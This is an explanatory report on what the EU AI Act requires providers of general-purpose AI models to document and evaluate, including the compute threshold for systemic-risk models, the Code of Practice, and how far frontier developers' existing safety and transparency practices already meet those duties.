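# What the EU AI Act requires general-purpose AI providers to document and evaluate, and how far frontier developers already do it

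## Which models and companies the rules cover

The EU AI Act is a regulation that sets common rules for artificial intelligence in all member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview calls it the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants, and sets stricter obligations for riskier uses. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which companies build such products, including OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the Act in 2021. The Parliament and the member states' governments later added the chapter on general-purpose models, among other changes, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

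Chapter V requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document them. Companies with the most capable models must also evaluate them, limit serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The leading developers were doing a good deal of this before any law required it, such as publishing reports on the safety testing of new models and policies on what they would do if a model became dangerous. People therefore often claim that these developers already comply. Checking that claim requires knowing which duties apply to which company, for which model and from what date. Much of this depends on an estimate of how much computation was used to train the model.

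### Models, providers and the market

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. The definition applies however the company distributes the model, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The definition is loose, and in July 2025 the European Commission published its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

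The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. If one firm commissions a model from another and then markets it, the firm that commissioned it is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository remains the provider. Companies outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it, and must normally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. A downstream provider is a company that builds another company's general-purpose model into its own AI system. It may have duties for that system under other parts of the Act, but the model's provider remains responsible for the duties that apply to the model. According to the European Commission's FAQ, an employer that only buys its staff licences for a model already on sale has no provider duties.

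Many of the duties depend on whether a provider has placed a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of business. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes selling access through a programming interface, posting the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) for download, and putting the model inside a chatbot or phone app. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model kept in-house falls outside the Act.

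If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU, and a customer then sells a product containing it in the EU, the Commission still treats the developer as the model's provider. The exception is when the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. The customer then becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's obligations.

### Two tiers of duties

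Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source releases. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", which this report calls systemic-risk models. The table condenses the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, and the EU AI Act's *Article 55*.

| Provision | Who | Duty |
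|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(a) | All providers | Write technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results; keep it current; give it to the authorities on request |
| 53(1)(b) | All providers | Give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties |
| 53(1)(c) | All providers | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
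| 53(1)(d) | All providers | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on an official template |
| 55(1)(a) | Systemic-risk models only | Evaluate the model, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) |
| 55(1)(b) | Systemic-risk models only | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources |
| 55(1)(c) | Systemic-risk models only | Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay |
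| 55(1)(d) | Systemic-risk models only | Ensure adequate cybersecurity |

Under the copyright policy, providers must in particular identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The cybersecurity duty is to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from unauthorised access, theft or leakage.

These articles are short and leave a lot open. Article 55 requires evaluation with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't list tests or set a pass mark. Most of the detail needed to assess a developer's practice comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

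The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, and the European Commission expects it to rise as models improve.

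A model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

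### Working out the computation

For most language models the sum is easy. The standard approximation, which appears in an annex to the European Commission's guidelines, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. It overstates the total for models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

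Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the threshold, and the law presumes it to be a systemic-risk model. Now keep the data and shrink the model to 8 billion parameters:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This model's training compute is about one-fourteenth of the threshold. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the threshold at roughly 111 billion parameters.

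The Commission still considers the smaller model a general-purpose model. The Act sets no numerical threshold for the lower tier, but the Commission's guidelines set one at more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The model must also be able to generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with a billion parameters takes about that much compute. Its eight example models, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

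This lower threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not covered, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is narrow. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can be covered if it is general enough.

Providers must generally count toward the total all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. If a developer has another model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the data are public. It need not count safety testing, failed experiments, or the training of a "parent" model in distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This last exclusion leaves a gap because a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability while staying well under 10^25 FLOP. It would then enter the upper tier only if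 its capabilities were found to be at the frontier or the Commission decided to place it there.

Providers may instead estimate compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples involves 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which peak at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Either way, the estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the provider's best judgement.

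### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the run begins. This means notification can be due before the model exists. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it.

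A provider can challenge the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The clearest ground is that the model cannot match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk and that the safeguards are part of complying with Article 55. The upper-tier duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and they end only when the Commission accepts the provider's argument. If the facts behind the acceptance change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

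In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of that chapter of the Code wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They worried that the 10^25 FLOP threshold would soon stop picking out the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, explore tests based on capability, and state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

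One of their two figures counts companies and the other counts models, and one company can have many models. The figure of 5 to 15 was also a drafting assumption, not a census. Still, the worry that a fixed number cannot track a relative standard for long seems sound to both regulators and developers that follow the leaders in scale.

 

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission had not done so in the text of 27 July 2026, although its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review. Until the threshold changes, providers can try to move a model out of the upper tier through rebuttal, and a model just over 10^25 FLOP has a better case as the frontier advances.

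### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute, and the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test.

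Often the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The guidelines then set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Since the large model in the example used far more than 10^25 FLOP, a modifier without that information becomes a provider at a lower level of compute than one who has it.

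A company whose modification crosses the threshold has Article 53 duties only for that modification, so it must document what it changed and the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the company must itself notify the Commission and meet Article 55.

### Open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation for authorities or the information for downstream providers. If they are based outside the EU, they also do not have to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

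To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it restricts use to research or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Providers also lose the exemption if they charge for access to the model, but they may sell optional support.

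The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model released it on these terms, it would have to provide only the copyright policy and the summary. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to meet every requirement in both articles, however open the release.

### What signing the Code does in law

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged it adequate, so a provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Providers can also choose another route, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but they must then persuade the Commission that their own measures suffice.

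Harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect than the Code. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats it as meeting its duties to the extent that the standard covers them. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, states that following the Code does not give this presumption. The law also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act that would have given it general validity across the EU. No harmonised standards exist yet for general-purpose models, since the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

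When a provider has signed all or some chapters of the Code, the European Commission focuses on whether it follows them, and may treat its commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. The Commission expects other providers to explain how their measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access. The Code is therefore a fair standard even for companies that have not signed it. Signing commits a company to one accepted way of complying with the Act, but does not show that the company keeps that commitment.

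### From what date

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, though it insisted that they were binding. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus had come into force days earlier, on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The press and companies often describe this law as a delay to the AI Act, and it does delay some parts of the Act.

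The European Parliament and Council postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and gave makers of existing generative systems four more months to mark their output as artificial. They gave providers of general-purpose models no similar relief and left the classification rules and duties in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) also describes the main obligations for these models as generally unchanged.

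A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. The provider need not retrain the model if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but it must disclose and justify any remaining non-compliance.

The European Commission accepted in its answers to frequently asked questions that this grace period could cover a release happening now. The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run, the initial training on a mass of general data, as the same model. If a company trains an old model further and announces it as a new product under a new name, it may still be the old model in law. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the grace period applies, since that can depend on training details the company has never published.

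## Why the duties resemble what developers already did

The duties resemble what developers already did partly because of timing. EU negotiators settled the outline of Chapter V in December 2023, within months of the first company safety policies, and the experts who wrote the Code then spent most of a year consulting the companies it would apply to. The overlap is largely deliberate, but a company that continues its earlier practices does not necessarily comply with the law.

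### Company practice before the law

The model card is the oldest of these practices. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed it in a paper they presented in 2019. They wanted every trained model to come with a short document giving the model's intended uses, limits and test results for different groups of people. OpenAI expanded the idea into the system card, which also covers the safeguards around a model. It wrote one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and a much longer one for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card describes how more than 50 outside experts probed the model for dangerous behaviour.

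Company safety policies came a little later, with some prompting from governments. Britain encouraged frontier companies to publish their policies before it hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both work roughly the same way. The company names dangerous abilities a model could have, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. It tests for these abilities and says in advance what safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches them.

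At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind before the next summit in February 2025. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The practice is recent. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with such policies by November 2025, and over half of the 12 had announced theirs that year. So at most five of them had a policy when the second draft of the Code came out in December 2024.

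### How the Code was drafted

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, organised the drafting of the code and appointed independent experts to lead it. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the process opened on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, companies that build on their models, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics. Four working groups discussed successive drafts, and participants could comment at the meetings or in writing. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the Commission.

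The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers during each round, starting on 23 October 2024, before a first draft existed. The European Commission ran these under the Chatham House rule, which lets attendees use what they hear but not say who said it, and promised the other participants high-level minutes. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that all the major technology companies took part and regarded doing so as strategic because it let them shape the rules directly.

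The drafters openly drew on what companies already did. The introduction to the third draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists "industry best practice" and the experience of providers among its influences. The safety chapter's two main documents reflect this. The Safety and Security Framework is a provider's written policy for assessing and limiting systemic risks across its models, and the Model Report applies that policy to a single model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) likens the framework to companies' existing safety policies and the report to their model cards. Henry Papadatos, who wrote the article, had given feedback on the drafts.

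Other parts of the Code have different origins. Its eighth commitment requires providers to decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who independently checks that work. These rules reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A developer could have tested its models thoroughly for years without dividing responsibility this way.

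The Code sets the "state of the art" as the standard for several of its central tasks. Providers that have signed the Code recognise in the safety chapter's preamble that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the phrase meant the best that companies currently do, the leading developers would meet the standard almost by definition.

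The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo from a policy non-profit, rejects that reading. The Code defines "state of the art" as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology", and the memo argues that this covers more than the practices providers accept among themselves. An academic could then raise the standard by publishing a better test, provided that it stood up to peer review or independent reproduction, and a developer that kept testing in the old way would fall behind. Neither the Act nor the Code settles who decides when the standard has moved, according to the memo. It proposes that the AI Office decide, counting only methods that are feasible, proportionate and open to independent checking. The Code doesn't include that proposal, but it does contain the definition behind it, and under that definition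 existing practice looks like the minimum the standard requires.

### The argument that developers already comply

Nobody disputes that frontier developers publish system cards, test new models for dangerous capabilities, bring in outsiders to attack the models and have written safety policies. The Code's drafters consulted these companies at every stage and borrowed the form of their documents. On this argument, the Code mostly codifies what the best of them already do, and the remaining work is paperwork: filling in a form, rearranging a policy under new headings and sending copies to the AI Office.

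Developers also have little reason to do less for Europe than elsewhere. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks a company is unlikely to build a separate model for another jurisdiction just to escape the Act, because of the cost of training one above 10^25 FLOP. If a developer releases the same model everywhere, most of its safety work on that model applies everywhere too.

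OpenAI has come closest to making this case. *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, in which OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, said that signing "reinforces many of the industry-leading safety and transparency measures" the company had pioneered. It listed OpenAI's system cards, network of outside testers and Preparedness Framework, and said this work had informed the development of a workable Code. OpenAI would sign only if the AI Board approved the text as it stood, and it called for simpler compliance for start-ups. A year later, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) again presented practices the company had followed "for years" as support for the Code.

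Anthropic wrote in its signing statement that the Code's mandatory Frameworks "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. But it also asked for flexibility and conceded that the industry was still developing best practices for assessing the systemic risks named in the Code. This somewhat weakens the premise that developers already did what the Code requires, since they could hardly have been following practices that weren't yet settled.

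The statements from Google and Microsoft support the argument less. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warns that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back European AI. It does not say that the company already did what the Code requires. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters only that the company would probably sign and still needed to read the documents, according to *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (Foo, 2025). Both companies signed. None of the four companies claimed in these statements to meet every duty already.

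The best evidence that the duties mainly add paperwork is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Code and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI, its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires, and the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. If that account is complete, OpenAI mainly had to write up its existing practices in another form.

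That account is probably incomplete. The new framework covers the four risks that every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July 2025 AI Frontiers reported that no company's policy dealt comprehensively with all four. For example, Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Adding a risk to a policy takes little writing, but a company that takes the addition seriously must also find ways to test for the risk and decide how much of it to accept.

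### Who refused, and where the Code goes further

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was not listed, nor were DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers of some of the strongest models with downloadable weights. Claims that frontier developers already comply usually refer to the companies that signed.

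Foo reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company refused to sign the Code because it created legal uncertainties for developers and its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He shared the fear of 45 European companies that this would throttle frontier AI in Europe. But the official position, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, is that the Code helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens".

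That dispute is over whether the Code requires more than the Act, which is a separate question from whether either requires more than companies were already doing. The Commission could be right that the Code adds nothing to the law, and the law could still require much that is new to companies.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Shah, 2025) quotes the company's view that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and reports that it considered the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, as Meta must for all of its duties. The chapter xAI signed applies only to the most advanced models, while the two it rejected apply to all general-purpose AI providers. Google also had reservations,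 which were about copyright, trade secrets and delay. Companies sometimes object for tactical reasons, but the pattern suggests that developers' existing practice may differ more from the Act's requirements on training data and disclosure than on safety testing, which gets most of the attention.

Even on safety, CSET judged in July 2025 that the chapter set a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". CSET relied on earlier assessments of the companies, which found that almost none had defined what level of risk it would accept, and that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Under the Code, a provider chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk but must fix them in advance, which makes it harder to relax them when a release date is near.

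Another difference, which Papadatos stressed, is that company policies mostly compared a model's test results with a capability threshold and required certain safeguards if the model reached it. The Code also requires developers to assess the probability and severity of the harm, and the steps by which it could come about. A developer may know that a model can help plan a cyberattack without knowing how many people would use it that way or what damage they would do. The Code also requires independent evaluators alongside the company's own, with some exceptions.

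Both assessments were made within weeks of the Code's publication, and companies have since rewritten their policies. They are good evidence that signing required most developers to change something, but weaker evidence of what those developers fail to do now. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, more systematically scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria.

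### Promises and conduct

A published safety policy describes what a company intends to do, but compliance depends on whether the company does it. An earlier set of promises offers a way to check whether companies follow through. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included commitments on outside testing of models, protecting model weights and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

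*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

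| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |

The average overstates how well the companies did as a group. They scored highest, at 92 per cent, on marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. Without that commitment, the average drops below 50 per cent. Frontier developers scored much better than the rest, which fits the claim that the leaders do most of what they promise.

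The resemblance is weaker in the details. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial testing covered every kind of risk named in the commitments. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting model weights, which Article 55 now requires, and no company got full marks. The average was 17 per cent. (The researchers also report 22.9 per cent, which does not match their scores for individual companies.) OpenAI, the top scorer, missed the points for reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses, although it says its system cards set out what its models can and can't do.

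The study measures disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't explain how can score zero on that commitment. A company can also earn the point with a document that describes a practice, whether or not anyone follows it. Some commitments, such as "advancing privacy", were so vague that the researchers had to decide for themselves what would count. The scores show that at the end of 2024 an outsider could confirm only about half of what the 16 companies had promised, and roughly three-quarters for the leading six, but they cannot establish that companies broke their promises.

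### What changes when the practice becomes a duty

A company can rewrite or withdraw a voluntary policy at any time. Anthropic says it has refined its own several times, in one case to clarify which attackers a security standard was meant to stop. Such changes can be improvements, and the Code allows them. But a signatory must keep its Framework at least at the state of the art, notify the AI Office of it, and attach a log to each update explaining what changed and why.

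According to the European Commission, a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time but must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55. Similarly, if OpenAI stopped publishing system cards, it would still have to document and evaluate its models.

The AI Office can now also check compliance by demanding information that providers have not disclosed. The White House commitments had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them, so Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the companies chose to reveal. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It had said earlier that if a signatory did not implement everything immediately after signing, it would presume good faith and not necessarily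 treat this as a breach.

### Similar laws in California and New York

Two American states have similarly turned developers' existing practices into legal requirements. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

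The California legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but concluded that the state still needed mandatory, standardised reporting because not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules matched with real cases, quotes these findings and gives Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B as an example of insufficient reporting. Mistral released the model in late 2023 with benchmark scores but very little about safety testing.

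New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's law. It too requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It was set to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states put more weight on publication than the EU does. Under the Code, a provider sends its full Framework and Model Reports to the AI Office but has to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or limit systemic risk. CSET criticised the Code for leaving outsiders little to examine. A developer that publishes its framework to comply with California's law gives the European public more to read than the Code might have required.

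## What must be written down for regulators, business customers and the public

Article 53 requires a provider to describe its model to three audiences. Regulators can demand a detailed technical file, companies that build on the model get a shorter set of information, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Frontier developers already had most of the material for the first two. The summary is the only one of the three that providers have to publish, and the large developers have done worst on it.

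### The technical file for regulators

Section 1 of the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what every provider must record, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A small company can therefore document less than Google, although the annex gives no rule for how much less.

The file opens with a general description of the model. This covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of AI system it can go into, the acceptable use policy (the provider's rules on what people may do with the model), the release date, the distribution methods and the licence. It also gives the number of parameters, the architecture (the layout of the network) and the form of the inputs and outputs, such as text or images.

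The rest of the documentation covers how the provider built the model. The provider must describe its training methods and key design choices, its reasons and assumptions, and what it designed the model to optimise for. It must record the type and origin of its data, how it obtained, selected and filtered the data, how many data points it used, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. It must also report computing resources, training time and energy consumption. Providers of systemic-risk models must also document their evaluations and adversarial testing.

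Providers can supply facts more easily than the reasons for their decisions. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that developers build datasets through improvised, repeated revisions, and that later documentation presents this process as a clean sequence of steps. Regulators could therefore receive a complete file in which the rationale was written after the fact.

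Energy is awkward for a more ordinary reason. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company may have no meter reading for its training run, so the annex allows an estimate based on the computing resources used. Take the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, training would take about 20 million chip-hours. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so

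20 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 14 million kilowatt-hours

or 14 gigawatt-hours. That leaves out the rest of the servers and the cooling. If the chips had averaged 35 per cent of their peak speed, the same sum would give about 20 gigawatt-hours. Two companies could honestly report quite different figures for similar runs. Article 53, as reproduced by the European Commission, empowers the Commission to lay down methods for measuring compute and energy so that providers' figures are comparable and verifiable.

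### What business customers get

The list for downstream providers, in the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*, is shorter and leaves out design rationale, compute and energy use. It repeats the general description, including the architecture and parameter count, and adds what an engineer needs to connect the model to a product: how it works with outside hardware and software, the relevant software versions, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs. On training, the provider only has to describe the type and origin of the data and how it curated them.

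These items are a minimum. Article 53 has the wider aim of ensuring that customers understand the model well enough to meet their own duties. This aim matters because a provider could fill in every line of Annex XII without disclosing how well the model performs.

Suppose a software firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of someone else's model. The Act treats this as a high-risk use, so the firm will have to document the tool's accuracy and risks once the postponed rules apply. If the model reads Polish CVs less reliably than English ones, the firm needs to know, but the annex doesn't specifically cover performance by language. A system card might include it, but many system cards concentrate on dangerous capabilities and general benchmarks. The firm may learn little from a test of whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

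The duty extends to companies that "intend to integrate" the model, so a firm still choosing between suppliers can ask for the information before it commits.

### How the Model Documentation Form works

The Code's transparency chapter combines the two annexes into one template, the Model Documentation Form. Signatories to that chapter fill it in for each model they place on the market and update it when something relevant changes. They must keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

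Marks beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. For model size, the AI Office can obtain the number of parameters to two significant figures, while downstream providers get a range. If a model had 400 billion parameters, the Office would see 4.0 × 10^11 and a downstream provider would see "100 to 500 billion".

Signatories must offer the downstream items to customers without being asked. If a customer needs more information to understand the model or meet its own duties, the provider normally has 14 days to supply it. Providers hand over the items meant for authorities only when the AI Office requests them, either for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for what it strictly needs. According to Mätzler, the first formal requests, in August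 2026, showed that the Office expected providers to have drafted their documentation already.

Article 78 requires authorities to keep the file confidential, including any trade secrets in it, so a provider cannot withhold a figure from them simply because it is commercially sensitive. A provider has more room to withhold information from customers, because Article 53 makes their entitlement subject to the protection of intellectual property and confidential business information. It is not clear from the text how far a provider can use that protection to cut back the minimum list in Annex XII, though the size ranges in the form are one practical compromise.

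The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of this documentation. It doesn't require them to.

### Which items developers already publish

The table compares the main items with what developers usually publish about closed frontier models, meaning those whose weights outsiders cannot download. Developers of downloadable models generally publish more about architecture and size, since anyone with the weights can work out both.

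| Item | Recipient | Usual public practice | What the duty adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Authorities and downstream providers | Published at launch | Little beyond copying |
| Release date, distribution and licence or terms | Authorities and downstream providers | Published at launch | Little beyond copying |
| Input and output types, with maximum sizes | Authorities and downstream providers; the annexes list sizes only for the latter | Published in developer documentation | Little beyond copying |
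| Technical means of integration | Authorities and downstream providers | Published in developer documentation | Little beyond copying |
| Architecture | Authorities and downstream providers | A general label, or nothing | Disclosure of something the company knows |
| Parameter count | Exact for the AI Office, a range for downstream providers | Usually secret | Disclosure of something the company knows |
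| Training methods, design choices and reasons | Authorities | An outline, with few reasons | Disclosure, and some writing up |
| Training compute and time | Authorities | Usually secret | Disclosure of something the company must estimate anyway |
| Type and origin of data | Authorities and downstream providers, with a separate public summary | A paragraph naming broad categories | Tracing and organising sources |
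| Data selection, quantity and checks for bias | Authorities | A short account of filtering | Disclosure, and probably new records |
| Energy consumption | Authorities | Rarely published for a training run | Measurement or estimation |

The claim that developers already comply is nearly true for the first four rows. They published this information because customers couldn't use the product without it.

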